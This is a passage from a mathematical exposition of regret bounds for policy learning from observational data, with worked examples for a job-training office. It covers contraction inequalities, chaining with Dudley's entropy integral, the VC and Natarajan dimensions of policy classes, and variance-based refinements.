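E_ε[ sup Σᵢ εᵢ hᵢ(uᵢ(π)) ] ≤ L·E_ε[ sup Σᵢ εᵢ uᵢ(π) ].

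Maurer credits a simple proof to Meir and Zhang. It replaces one function at a time. Fix all signs except ε₁ and write r(π) for the rest of the sum. The average over ε₁ is half the supremum, over pairs of policies π and π′, of

h₁(u₁(π)) − h₁(u₁(π′)) + r(π) + r(π′).

The difference of the first two terms is at most L·|u₁(π) − u₁(π′)|. Removing the absolute value doesn't change the supremum, because swapping π and π′ flips the sign of the difference inside it and leaves r(π) + r(π′) unchanged. The bound is therefore half the supremum of L·u₁(π) − L·u₁(π′) + r(π) + r(π′), which is the original average with L·u₁ in place of h₁(u₁). Repeating this for the other people proves the inequality. Maurer notes that the right-hand side needs an extra factor of two when there is an absolute value around the sums.

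Capping every person's term Zᵢ(π) at some level biases the welfare estimate, but by contraction it cannot increase the complexity, because capping has L = 1. Multiplying by Γᵢ is Lipschitz with constant M/η, so contraction also gives R ≤ (M/η)·R₀, where R₀ is the average of sup (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢπ(Xᵢ). R₀ depends only on the policies and the distribution of characteristics, not on the scores. For single cutoffs, R₀ is at most 1/√n, which again gives 0.02.

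Removing the scores this way treats everyone as if they had the largest possible score. Suppose 1% of applicants had a 1% chance of an offer and everyone else had a 50% chance. Then M/η is 100, and contraction gives R ≤ 1. The random-walk argument instead depends on the average squared score, which is below 5, and gives R ≤ 0.023.

A policy can also be a treatment probability that varies smoothly with characteristics. Consider a linear index γ·x, where the coefficient vector γ has length at most B and the characteristics have length at most q. The complexity of these indexes is at most Bq/√n, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The logistic function, which turns an index into a probability, is Lipschitz with constant 1/4, so Dal Torrione and colleagues can extend the 1/√n rate from linear to logistic policies. With B = 5 and q = 2, the office would have R₀ ≤ 0.025 and R ≤ 0.05. This argument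 does not apply to a hard cutoff, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 is not Lipschitz.

### Several treatments

With K treatments, a policy's decision for one person is a vector with a one for the chosen treatment and zeros elsewhere. The scalar proof then fails at the step with the absolute value. In its place stands the Euclidean distance between two vectors, and a single random sign cannot reproduce that distance. Maurer's solution is to give every coordinate its own sign. By Khintchine's inequality, the length of a vector v is at most √2 times the average of |Σₖ εₖvₖ|. The rest of the proof goes through and yields

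E_ε[ sup Σᵢ εᵢ hᵢ(uᵢ(π)) ] ≤ √2·L·E_ε[ sup Σᵢ Σₖ εᵢₖ uᵢₖ(π) ],

where uᵢ(π) is now a vector with coordinates uᵢₖ(π), and L refers to Euclidean distance.

The bound can fail if it keeps one sign per person and puts the length of the vector Σᵢ εᵢuᵢ(π) on the right, though that form is a more natural guess. Maurer shows this with n points that each lie at distance 1 along a separate axis. For any subset of these points, the class contains a function that keeps the subset and sends the other points to zero, and h is the length of each output vector. These functions can fit any pattern of signs, so the left side is at least n/2. The vectors on the right are perpendicular, so their signed sum has length at most √n. At n = 10,000, the left side is at least 5,000 and the length on the right is at most 100.

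For ordinary welfare, the scalar inequality can give a tighter bound than the vector inequality. A person's term is a sum over treatments of score times decision, so the analyst can bound each treatment's part with the scalar inequality and add the results. This gives M/η times the sum of the K separate complexities, without the √2. However, the sum ignores that one policy determines all the decisions, a link that Maurer's joint form can retain. With only two treatments, using the single score Γᵢ is better still. For the office's cutoffs, the single score gives 0.02, adding the two parts gives 0.04, and applying the vector inequality before adding gives 0.057.

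The vector version is necessary when the term is not a sum. Dal Torrione and colleagues study households in which one member's treatment affects the others, so each term contains the product of all members' treatment probabilities. For households of up to m people, that product is Lipschitz with constant √m. They bound the complexity by √2·m^(3/2)·(M/η) times that of the policy class. For households of four, this multiplier is about 11 before including the factor M/η from the scores.

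Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, reduce the factor K to √K, times a constant and a power of a logarithm. Their result applies to functions that change by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. Inverse-propensity terms meet this condition with L = M/η because only one of a person's K scores is nonzero. However, the bound uses the complexity on the worst possible sample instead of the actual one, and Foster and Rakhlin prove that no bound based on the actual sample can avoid a factor of order K. At the office's sample size, the logarithmic factor is about 10 for a class like the cutoffs, so even if the unspecified constant were 1, the new factor would be smaller than √2·K only with about 50 treatments or more.

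## Covering numbers, chaining and the entropy integral

Unlike Massart's lemma, chaining uses the similarity between policies. It bounds the Rademacher complexity by a constant times (M/η)·κ(Π)/√n. The entropy integral κ(Π) depends only on how many policies it takes to approximate the whole class at each level of accuracy.

### Hamming distance and covering numbers

Take any finite list of points x₁, …, xₘ, which may include repeats. The Hamming distance between two policies is the fraction of these points at which they choose different treatments:

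H(π, π′) = (1/m) Σⱼ 1{π(xⱼ) ≠ π′(xⱼ)}.

For a given list of points, a cover of radius h is a set of policies in Π such that every policy in Π lies within Hamming distance h of at least one of them. The Hamming covering number N_H(h) is the largest value that the size of the smallest cover takes over all lists of any length, so it depends on neither the population nor the sample size. *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources* (2024) uses the same definition for people pooled from several data sources.

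For policies that offer the course to everyone above some age, N_H(h) is 1/h, rounded up. If we order the policies by cutoff and pick as many as possible that are each more than h from the next, the distances between neighbors add up to at most 1, so we can pick at most 1/h policies, rounded up. These policies form a cover, because we could have added any policy that was more than h from all of them. On an unfavorable list of points, no smaller cover exists. A hundred cutoffs are therefore enough to match any cutoff on all but 1% of the people, whether the sample has 10,000 people or 10 million.

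The Hamming distance counts disagreements, but the complexity depends on how much those disagreements change the welfare estimate. With two treatments, the relevant part of person i's term is Γᵢπ(Xᵢ). Two policies that disagree about person i differ there by |Γᵢ|, which is at most M/η, and they do not differ at all where they agree. The root-mean-square difference between their terms is therefore

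d(π, π′) = √( (1/n) Σᵢ Γᵢ²·(π(Xᵢ) − π′(Xᵢ))² ) ≤ (M/η)·√H(π, π′).

So policies that disagree on a fraction ε² of the sample are at most a distance (M/η)·ε apart. (Here ε is a scale, while εᵢ is still a random sign.) This distance matters because when the differences are multiplied by random signs, their average has standard deviation d/√n. For example, two of the office's policies that disagree on 1% of applicants have d ≤ 0.2, a tenth of the largest possible value. Their signed averages typically differ by no more than about 0.002.

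The entropy integral adds up the covering numbers over all such scales:

κ(Π) = ∫₀¹ √(ln N_H(ε²)) dε.

*Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* notes that the entropy integral in Richard Dudley's 1967 article has ε where this one has ε². Dudley worked with root-mean-square distances, so he didn't need to convert them.

### One cover

The simplest use of a cover replaces each policy with the nearest member of a single cover of radius h. The two disagree on at most hn people, and each disagreement changes the signed sum by at most M/η, whatever the signs. Massart's lemma handles the members of the cover. Together these give

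R̂ ≤ (M/η)·[ h + √(2·ln N_H(h)/n) ].

For the office's single cutoffs, the best cover has 342 policies and gives R̂ ≤ 0.074, of which only 0.006 is approximation error. Applying Massart's lemma to all 10,001 assignments gave 0.086, so leaving out 97% of them lowers the bound by only 0.012.

A single cover also cannot remove the factor √(ln n). For a class of VC dimension v, ln N_H(h) grows roughly like v·ln(1/h). Athey and Wager (2021), in *Supplement to "Policy Learning with Observational Data"*, use the bound 5v·ln(1/h) for h below 1/2 and v of at least 2. To keep the approximation error at order 1/√n, h must be of order 1/√n. Then ln(1/h) is about half of ln n, and the bound has order (M/η)·√(v·ln(n)/n). A larger h makes the approximation error too big, and a smaller h increases the logarithm.

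### The chain

Chaining uses a sequence of increasingly fine covers. A coarse cover has few members, so taking a maximum over them adds little to the bound, even though they are far apart. Finer covers have more members, but each member is close to one in the previous cover, so only the small difference between the two remains to be bounded.

For j = 0, 1, 2, …, take a smallest cover of radius 4⁻ʲ on the people in the sample. It has at most Nⱼ = N_H(4⁻ʲ) members. Let πⱼ be the member closest to π. By the conversion above, d(π, πⱼ) ≤ (M/η)·2⁻ʲ. The cover for j = 0 needs only one policy, because the Hamming distance between two policies is at most 1. The chain can stop at the first J with 4ᴶ > n, which is J = 7 for 10,000 people, because policies less than 1/n apart in Hamming distance agree on everyone in the sample.

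On the sample, every policy is therefore a telescoping sum:

π = π₀ + (π₁ − π₀) + (π₂ − π₁) + … + (π_J − π_{J−1}).

We multiply by the scores and the random signs and take the supremum over π. The π₀ term has mean zero because π₀ is the same for all policies. The supremum of the remaining sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we only need to bound each link πⱼ − πⱼ₋₁ separately.

Both ends of a link are close to π, so by the triangle inequality its length is at most

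(M/η)·(2⁻ʲ + 2⁻ʲ⁺¹) = 3·(M/η)·2⁻ʲ.

There are at most Nⱼ·Nⱼ₋₁ ≤ Nⱼ² different links at level j. Massart's lemma for a list of N vectors with root-mean-square size at most d gives d·√(2·ln N/n), so level j contributes at most

3·(M/η)·2⁻ʲ·√(2·ln(Nⱼ²)/n) = 6·(M/η)·2⁻ʲ·√(ln Nⱼ/n).

It remains to turn the sum over levels into an integral. The interval from 2⁻ʲ⁻¹ to 2⁻ʲ has width 2⁻ʲ/2, and everywhere on it N_H(ε²) is at least Nⱼ, because smaller radii need larger covers. Each term 2⁻ʲ·√(ln Nⱼ) is thus at most twice the integral of √(ln N_H(ε²)) over its interval. Adding them up gives Dudley's bound for policies:

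R̂ ≤ 12·(M/η)/√n · ∫₀^{1/2} √(ln N_H(ε²)) dε ≤ 12·(M/η)·κ(Π)/√n.

*Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing* (2026) gives the same derivation for general function classes and gets the same constant. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) verified a version of the theorem in the proof checker Lean. Their integral also stops at half the largest size.

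By symmetrization, the expected regret of EWM is at most 24·(M/η)·κ(Π)/√n. For a class of finite VC dimension, the factor √(ln n) disappears because √(ln Nⱼ) grows only like √j while the links shrink like 2⁻ʲ, so the sum over levels stays bounded as a larger sample adds more of them.

Building the chain backwards from the finest approximation lowers the constant from 12 to 4√2 ≈ 5.7. In this construction, πⱼ₋₁ is the member of the level j−1 cover closest to πⱼ instead of the one closest to π. Each πⱼ then has only one possible predecessor, so level j has at most Nⱼ links, each of length at most 2·(M/η)·2⁻ʲ. Athey and Wager describe such a chain as having no branching, and *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* builds its approximations in the same backward order.

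### Dudley's bound for a single cutoff

For single cutoffs, κ(Π) is the integral of √(ln(1/ε²)) with 1/ε² rounded up, which is about 1.37. With M/η = 2 and n = 10,000, the textbook bound is

12 × 2 × 1.37/100 ≈ 0.33.

Without the rounding, κ would be √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 (here π is the mathematical constant) and the bound would be 0.30. Both bounds are more than three times the one obtained by counting the assignments.

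| Method | Bound on R̂ for single cutoffs, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.020 |
| Massart's lemma, all assignments, after subtracting 1/2 from π(x) | 0.043 |
| One cover of 342 policies | 0.074 |
| Massart's lemma, all assignments | 0.086 |
| Chain without branching, seven levels added up | 0.088 |
| Textbook chain, seven levels added up | 0.187 |
| Textbook integral from 0 to 1/2 | 0.215 |
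| 12·(M/η)·κ(Π)/√n | 0.33 |

Most of the excess comes from steps that simplify the proof. Replacing the sum with an integral raises the bound from 0.187 to 0.215, and extending the integral from 1/2 to 1 raises it to 0.33, although no link in the chain requires that range. Counting pairs of policies and measuring each link through π more than doubles the result. The chain without branching avoids both, but its bound is still more than four times the random-walk bound because it adds up the worst case at each of the seven levels, as if one policy could have the worst link at every level.

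Chaining's better rate gives a smaller bound only in very large samples. Massart's bound for all assignments is 2·√(2·ln(n + 1)/n). The textbook chaining bound is 32.8/√n, which is smaller only when √(ln n) exceeds 11.6, at about 10⁵⁸ people. The chain without branching gives a smaller bound than Massart's once there are about 20,000 people. However, subtracting 1/2 from π(x) halves Massart's bound and leaves a chaining bound unchanged, because chaining uses only differences between policies. Even the chain without branching improves on the halved bound only with more than 10¹⁷ people.

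So for a simple class and a sample of ordinary size, the office should count assignments rather than use the entropy integral. Chaining matters for theory because it shows that the logarithm in the simpler bounds comes from the proof method rather than from the learning problem itself.

### When the integral diverges

With two treatments, κ(Π) is finite if and only if Π has finite VC dimension. Athey and Wager recall that a class has finite VC dimension if and only if ln N_H(h) is at most a constant times ln(1/h) for h below 1/2. The entropy integral converges under this bound. A class of infinite VC dimension can label arbitrarily many points in every possible way. For h < 1/2, the share of these labelings within distance h of any single policy tends to zero as the number of points grows, so N_H(h) is infinite.

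Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's example of such a class is the set of scholarship rules with a grade cutoff that rises with parental income. If applicants' grades rise with income, then for any subset of them, some rule in the class selects exactly that subset. A typical sample is much easier to cover than this worst case. If grades and income vary smoothly in the population, the logarithm of the covering number on the sample grows only like 1/h. At h = ε² its square root grows like 1/ε, so the integral still diverges at zero, but only logarithmically.

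The remedy is to end the chain early. Write N(u) for the number of policies it takes to come within root-mean-square distance u of every policy on the actual sample, and let c be the largest root-mean-square size of any policy's terms. The version that Sonoda and colleagues verified states that, for every α between 0 and c/2,

R̂ ≤ 4α + (12/√n)·∫_α^{c/2} √(ln N(u)) du.

The covers have radii c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on. Chaining stops at the last radius greater than 2α, which is at most 4α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder of the chain contributes at most that radius. The integral only needs to extend down to half that radius, which is still greater than α. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives the bound already minimized over α.

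The dissertation *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) uses the truncated form for an online learning problem in which the logarithm of the covering number grows like 1/u², apart from a factor of ln n. Setting α = 8/√n gives a rate of √(ln³(n)/n), whereas the full integral would give no bound. For the scholarship rules, the truncated bound has order ln(n)/√n.

For policies, the remainder after the last cover is smaller than the general formula allows. If that cover has Hamming radius ε², each policy disagrees with its nearest element of the cover on at most a fraction ε² of the sample, so the remainder is at most (M/η)·ε² rather than (M/η)·ε. This gives a faster rate for very rich classes. If the logarithm of the covering number grows like h⁻² in the Hamming radius h, bounding the remainder by Cauchy–Schwarz gives a complexity bound of order n^(−1/4), while counting disagreements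 gives n^(−1/3).

### Several treatments

With more than two treatments, each person has a score for each treatment. Switching person i from treatment b to a changes that person's term by the difference between the two scores. Some disagreements between policies therefore matter much more than others, and the proof needs a distance that gives them more weight.

Let gᵢ be the largest difference between any two of person i's scores, and let Δᵢ(π, π′) be the difference between the scores of the treatments that π and π′ choose for person i. Define the score-weighted distance by

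D(π, π′)² = Σᵢ Δᵢ(π, π′)² / Σᵢ gᵢ².

This distance lies between 0 and 1, and covering the class to within ε in it takes at most N_H(ε²) policies.

The proof replaces the weights with repeated points. It uses a list of about m points in which the number of copies of person i's characteristics is proportional to gᵢ², rounded up. Rounding adds at most n points. A smallest cover of radius ε² for this list has at most N_H(ε²) members. If π and π′ disagree on at most a fraction ε² of the list, the people they disagree about have at most a share ε²·(1 + n/m) of the total weight Σᵢ gᵢ². Since Δᵢ² is at most gᵢ² for these people and zero for everyone else, D(π, π′) ≤ ε·√(1 + n/m). As m grows without limit, the last factor tends to 1. This construction is why N_H is defined by the worst list of any length, with repeats allowed.

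The chaining argument from the two-treatment proof still works, with the root mean square of gᵢ in place of M/η. For inverse-propensity scores, gᵢ is at most M/η, so the number of treatments enters the bound only through κ(Π). Vector contraction inequalities, by contrast, multiply the complexity by a factor that grows with the number of treatments.

The four-step proof of the bound in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* uses a score-weighted distance, but divides by the largest value that Σᵢ Δᵢ² takes for any two policies in the class instead of by Σᵢ gᵢ². The covering inequality can fail with this smaller divisor. An example is the class of policies that each offer the course only to applicants with one exact earnings figure. If all 10,000 applicants have different earnings and scores of equal size, any two policies that treat someone in the sample differ on exactly two people. This is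 the largest difference in the class, so their distance is 1, and a cover of radius 1/2 needs more than 10,000 policies. But N_H(1/4) is at most 4, because at most three earnings figures can each account for more than a quarter of any list.

The published argument chooses the copies after the pair of policies, but a cover for one list may not cover another. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) chooses the copies first, using each person's largest possible difference, which is the order used above.

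The rest of the four-step argument still holds with the larger divisor. The first step constructs the chain without branching. The second shows that fine scales are negligible in large samples. It assumes that ln N_H(h) grows no faster than h^(−ω) for some ω below 1/2, and compares two levels, one near (1 − ω)·log₂ n and one half as deep. Beyond the deeper level, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the error by a term of order n^(ω−1). Between the two levels, the proof takes a single jump for each policy. Because the chain doesn't branch, there are no more distinct jumps than members of the deeper cover, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound can control them all.

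The third step adds up the remaining coarse levels, again using Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound at each one, and obtains a multiple of κ(Π) + 8. The 8 comes from converting probabilities into an average. For single cutoffs it is almost six times as large as κ(Π), and chaining with Massart's lemma avoids it. The fourth step uses Talagrand's inequality to replace the sample-dependent divisor with a population variance. If the divisor is Σᵢ gᵢ², taking its average is enough.

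That variance can be far smaller than the average of gᵢ² when all policies in the class are similar, but a correct bound then has to include a logarithm. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bounds regret for a class of complexity d whose policies are at most r apart. The main term is of order r·(1 + √(ln(1/r)))·√(d/n). If each policy treats one of 100 equal age groups, any two policies differ on only 2% of people. But the policy that best fits the random signs is still the one with the largest of 100 independent sums, and the logarithm accounts for taking that maximum.

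"Negligible" is also only asymptotic in the second step. For large enough n, the proof bounds the jump between the two levels by 8/√(n ln n). At 10,000 people this bound is 0.026, more than the random-walk bound on the entire complexity of the single-cutoff class. The theorem therefore contains an unspecified remainder and is not a finite-sample bound. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* avoids this by continuing the chain to level log₂ n, rounded up, and including every link in the main sum. The remainder is then smaller than the main term by a factor of order √n, with an explicit constant.

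## How complex common policy classes are

Applying the chaining bound to a policy class requires a value for the entropy integral κ(Π). For two treatments, we can get this value from the VC dimension.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of people if, for every subset, some policy in the class treats exactly that subset. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

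The class of policies that offer the course to applicants below both an age cutoff and an earnings cutoff has v = 2. It shatters, for example, a pair in which one applicant is 25 and earned $14,000 and the other is 35 and earned $8,000. Cutoffs of 40 years and $15,000 treat both. Lowering the age cutoff to 30 treats only the first, lowering the earnings cutoff to $10,000 instead treats only the second, and very low cutoffs treat neither. The class cannot shatter any three people, because a policy that treats both the oldest and the highest earner treats all three.

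Shattering v people takes 2ᵛ different policies, so v is at most log₂|Π| for a finite list of policies Π. The 1,024 policies that decide separately for ten groups reach this limit, with v = 10. A list of 1,000 policies that each treat everyone above an age cutoff has v = 1, because no cutoff can treat the younger of two people without the older. If the office may also treat everyone below a cutoff, v rises to 2, the figure that Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan give for threshold rules.

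The number of parameters in a policy class is not a reliable guide to its VC dimension v. The class of rules "treat if sin(θx) is positive" has one parameter, θ, but infinite VC dimension.

### From the VC dimension to the √(v/n) rate

David Haussler proved in 1995 that

N_H(h) ≤ e·(v + 1)·(2e/h)ᵛ.

Taking logarithms at h = ε² gives

ln N_H(ε²) ≤ 1 + ln(v + 1) + v·(1 + ln 2) + 2v·ln(1/ε).

The entropy integral averages the square root of the left side over ε between 0 and 1. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at most the square root of the average. Since ln(1/ε) averages 1,

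κ(Π)² ≤ 1 + ln(v + 1) + v·(3 + ln 2) ≤ (4 + 2·ln 2)·v.

Hence κ(Π) ≤ 2.33·√v, which is slightly tighter than the 2.5·√v in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*. The textbook chaining bound then implies that EWM's expected regret is at most 56·(M/η)·√(v/n).

This establishes the rate, but the constant is far too large for the office. With 10,000 people and a single cutoff, the bound is 1.12, more than the whole range of outcomes. Counting assignments works better here too. Sauer's lemma states that a class of VC dimension v produces at most

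C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, v)

different assignments on n people, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For the age and earnings cutoffs this is about 50 million. Massart's lemma, after subtracting 1/2 from π(x), then bounds R̂ by 0.060.

### Linear eligibility scores

A linear eligibility score adds up a person's p characteristics with chosen weights, and the policy treats everyone whose score reaches a cutoff. These rules have VC dimension p + 1. They shatter p + 1 people in general position (for p = 2, three people not on a line) because a linear function plus a constant can take any values at those points. They cannot shatter p + 2 points because, by Radon's theorem, any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. A linear rule that treated exactly one group would have to both treat and not treat a point in the overlap.

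For the office, Sauer's and Massart's lemmas bound R̂ by 0.072 with two characteristics and by 0.13 with ten. With 1,000 characteristics, the bound is about 0.8, so we can learn almost nothing about welfare from it.

Budget limits and similar constraints do not make matters worse. As Athey and Wager note, they only remove policies from the class.

### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a sequence of questions such as "is earnings below $12,000?", and each answer determines the next question. Let the depth L be the number of questions on each path. A full tree then has 2ᴸ − 1 questions and 2ᴸ leaves, each with a treatment. (*Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* also counts the leaves as a layer, so its depth-3 trees have depth 2 here.)

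Athey and Wager bound ln N_H(h) by a constant times

2ᴸ·(ln(1/h) + ln p + L).

The term L comes from approximating each leaf separately. To keep the total error below h, each of the 2ᴸ leaves must be accurate to within h/2ᴸ, and taking the logarithm of that precision produces L.

Approximating the tree from the top down reduces L to ln L. At each question, keep the variable and move the cutoff to the nearest point on a grid that separates the people who reach that question into groups of at most a fraction h/L. Only that fraction of them can then go the wrong way. The questions at one level divide the sample among them, so each level misdirects at most a fraction h/L of the whole sample, and all L levels together at most h. Each question has p variables and at most L/h + 1 grid points to choose from, and each leaf has K treatments. Therefore

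ln N_H(h) ≤ (2ᴸ − 1)·[ln p + ln(L/h + 1)] + 2ᴸ·ln K.

Jensen's inequality now gives

κ(Π)² ≤ (2ᴸ − 1)·[ln p + ln(L + 1) + 2] + 2ᴸ·ln K.

For depth-2 trees with ten variables and two treatments, κ(Π) is at most 4.4. *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (2022) shows that the VC dimension of trees with S questions is at most of order S·ln(S·p), and a direct count limits it to 28 in this example. Using this limit in Haussler's bound gives κ(Π) ≤ 10.4, which is much weaker.

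Depth matters far more than the number of variables. On n people, trees of depth L that choose among p variables and K actions produce at most (p(n + 1))^(2ᴸ − 1) · K^(2ᴸ) different assignments. For the office, with ten variables and depth 2, this count bounds R̂ by 0.086. With 1,000 variables the bound rises only to 0.101, because the tree can still use at most three of them. With ten variables, the bound rises to 0.131 at depth 3 and 0.39 at depth 6.

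The depth L can still grow with the sample size n. If L is β·log₂ n for some β below 1, then 2ᴸ is n^β, and the regret bound shrinks like n^(−(1−β)/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

### Several treatments and the Natarajan dimension

With more than two treatments, shattering can be defined in several ways. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) uses the definition behind the Natarajan dimension. A policy class shatters a set of people if we can pick two different candidate treatments for each person so that, for every way of assigning each person one of their two candidates, some policy in the class makes that assignment. The Natarajan dimension d_N is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and with two treatments it equals the VC dimension.

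Kato, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Experimental Design for Policy Learning*, state the link to the entropy integral:

κ(Π) ≤ C·√(d_N·ln K),

where C is a universal constant. (They write d for K, a letter they otherwise use for the number of characteristics.) *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) relies on the same relationship.

A short argument explains the logarithm. Suppose that N policies all lie more than h apart on some list of points, and draw s points from the list at random. Two given policies agree on all s points with probability at most exp(−hs). If s is 2·ln(N)/h, rounded up, a union bound over pairs shows that some draw tells all N policies apart. But Haussler and Philip Long's extension of Sauer's lemma limits the number of different assignments on s points to (e·s·K²/(2·d_N)) to the power d_N, for s of at least d_N. So N cannot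 exceed this number, and solving for N gives

ln N ≤ C·d_N·(ln K + ln(1/h)).

If every policy that could be added to the N policies is within h of one of them, the N policies form a cover. The same bound therefore holds for ln N_H(h), and Jensen's inequality gives the bound on κ(Π).

The factor √(ln K) cannot be dropped from this link between the Natarajan dimension and κ(Π). The class of K policies that each give everybody the same treatment has Natarajan dimension 1. But any two of these policies disagree about everyone, so every cover of radius below 1 needs all K, and κ(Π) = √(ln K).

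The number of treatments also affects d_N itself. A multi-treatment linear rule computes a separate linear score for each treatment and picks the highest. Liu and Li (2026), in *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors*, show that with m features and no separate intercepts, d_N is exactly m·(K − 1) − 1, one less than the number of free weights. This holds when m and K are at least 3 and no two treatments have the same weights. With five treatments and age, earnings and a constant as the features, d_N is at most 11.

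For trees, the bound on d_N grows only logarithmically with K. Jin (2022), in *Upper bounds on the Natarajan dimensions of some function classes*, compares the 2ᴺ assignments needed to shatter N people with the number that trees can produce, and concludes that d_N is at most of order L·2ᴸ·ln(pK). Solving the resulting inequality more carefully reduces this order to 2ᴸ·(L + ln(pK)).

Jin also bounds d_N for neural networks with q weights by a constant times K·q². With 1,000 weights and two treatments, K·q² is two million, so this bound is useless to an office with 10,000 people. The bound may greatly overstate the true dimension, and Jin leaves open whether its dependence on K can be improved.

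### Classes with polynomial entropy

Some classes have so many different policies that the logarithm of the covering number grows like a power of 1/h. Suppose that on the sample it is at most D·h^(−ω), for constants D and ω > 0. At h = ε² its square root is √D·ε^(−ω). Ending the chain at scale α then gives a bound of order

(M/η)·[α + √(D/n)·∫_α^1 ε^(−ω) dε],

where the first term is the remainder after the last cover. The rate depends on ω:

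- For ω < 1, the integral is at most 1/(1 − ω) even with α = 0, so the rate stays n^(−1/2). The constant grows as ω approaches 1.
- For ω = 1, the integral is ln(1/α). Setting α = n^(−1/2) gives a rate of ln(n)/√n.
- For ω > 1, the integral grows like α^(1−ω). Balancing it against the remainder gives α = n^(−1/(2ω)), which is also the rate.

Counting disagreements reduces the remainder from α to α², as before, and improves the last rate to n^(−1/(ω+1)). At ω = 3, the rate is n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/6).

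The main theorem of *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* requires ω < 0.5, although the entropy integral is finite for every ω < 1. Its proof replaces separate links with a single jump, which is negligible relative to 1/√n only when ω < 0.5. Keeping the separate links requires only ω < 1.

This difference has no effect for any fixed class with finitely many treatments, because the theorem states its condition in terms of N_H, which is defined by the worst list of points. If the Natarajan dimension is infinite, N_H(h) is infinite for every h < 1/2, so the condition fails for every ω. If the dimension is finite, ln N_H(h) grows only like ln(1/h), so the condition holds for every ω > 0. The log covering number can grow polynomially in 1/h only for covers of typical samples, which depend on how characteristics are distributed.

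### Monotone rules in two variables

The scholarship rules with a grade cutoff that rises with parental income show why the distribution matters. Their VC dimension is infinite because, in a group of any size whose grades rise strictly with income, they can select any subset of students. The cutoff at each student's income equals that student's grade if the student is chosen, and otherwise lies just above it, below the next higher grade in the group.

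The class is manageable if students are spread out, meaning that income and grades, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, have a joint density of at most B. If we divide the unit square into k × k equal cells, a rising cutoff passes through at most about 2k of them, and each cell holds at most a share B/k² of the population. Rounding the cutoff to cell edges therefore changes the decision for at most about a share 2B/k of the population, and for roughly that share of a large sample. There are at most 4ᵏ rounded cutoffs, so with h = 2B/k, the logarithm of the covering number is at most about 2.8·B/h. This is the case ω = 1, with rate ln(n)/√n.

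Chaining matters more here than for classes of finite VC dimension, where it removes only a logarithmic factor from the bound. With a single cover, the best h and the resulting complexity bound are both of order n^(−1/3).

The density assumption fails if income determines grades exactly. All students then lie on one rising curve, and the cells along it can contain the whole population. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan note that without any restriction on the distribution, no method has a guaranteed rate for a class of infinite VC dimension when characteristics are continuous. They approximate the monotone rules by simpler classes.

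Other shape restrictions give different values of ω. If the grade cutoff is a smooth function of income with a bounded second derivative, ω is 1/2 and the rate returns to n^(−1/2), although the VC dimension is still infinite. Rules that are monotone in three variables have ω = 2, because the boundary between treated and untreated people is a surface that crosses about k² cells. Halving the error bound for these rules takes eight times as many people.

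The table lists the rates at which the regret bounds shrink, without constants or the factor M/η. The last three rows assume that characteristics have a bounded density.

| Policy class | Complexity | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list | ln N_H(h) ≤ ln\|Π\| | √(ln\|Π\|/n) |
| One cutoff, fixed direction | v = 1 | 1/√n |
| One cutoff, either direction | v = 2 | 1/√n |
| Linear score, p variables | v = p + 1 | √(p/n) |
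| Linear scores, K treatments | d_N of order p·K | √(p·K·ln(K)/n) |
| Trees of depth L, K treatments | ln N_H(h) of order 2ᴸ·(ln(1/h) + ln(pLK)) | √(2ᴸ·ln(pLK)/n) |
| Smooth cutoff in two variables | v infinite, ω = 1/2 | 1/√n |
| Monotone rules, two variables | v infinite, ω = 1 | ln(n)/√n |
| Monotone rules, three variables | v infinite, ω = 2 | n^(−1/3) |

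## Replacing the range of the scores by their variance

All the rates in the table include the factor M/η, the largest value one person's term can take. Most terms are far smaller, and a bound that uses their variance can be many times tighter.

### What the range overstates

Suppose the office had offered the course to only 5% of applicants, chosen at random, and that half of all people find work. Under the policy "offer it to everyone", a person's term is 20 if they got an offer and found work, and zero otherwise. One person in 40 has the value 20, so the second moment (the average square) is 400/40 = 10, while the squared range is 400. For outcomes between 0 and M, the second moment under any policy π is

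E[Y(π(X))² / p(π(X) | X)] ≤ M²/η.

The second moment contains the square of the weight 1/p(π(X) | X), but only a fraction p(π(X) | X) of people with covariates X receive that weight, so averaging over them cancels one of the two factors of 1/p(π(X) | X). The root of the second moment is therefore at most M/√η, or 4.5 instead of 20.

The gap is wider if only a few people have small propensities. Suppose the course has no effect, 10% of applicants live far from the training center and had a 5% chance of an offer, and everyone else had a 50% chance. M/η is still 20, but the second moment of a term is at most 0.5 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.9 for every policy, and the variance is at most 1.65. The score Γᵢ, the difference between a person's terms with and without the course, has a root mean square of 1.69.

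For single age cutoffs, contraction with M/η bounds E[G] by 0.4, while the random-walk argument, which uses the root mean square of the scores, gives 2 × 1.69/√n = 0.034. In an earlier draft, Athey and Wager note that this root mean square can replace M/η in Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound in large samples. The root mean square is at most M/√(η(1 − η)), so for small η they cannot be right that M/η is optimal for an analyst who knows only M and η.

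### Talagrand's inequality

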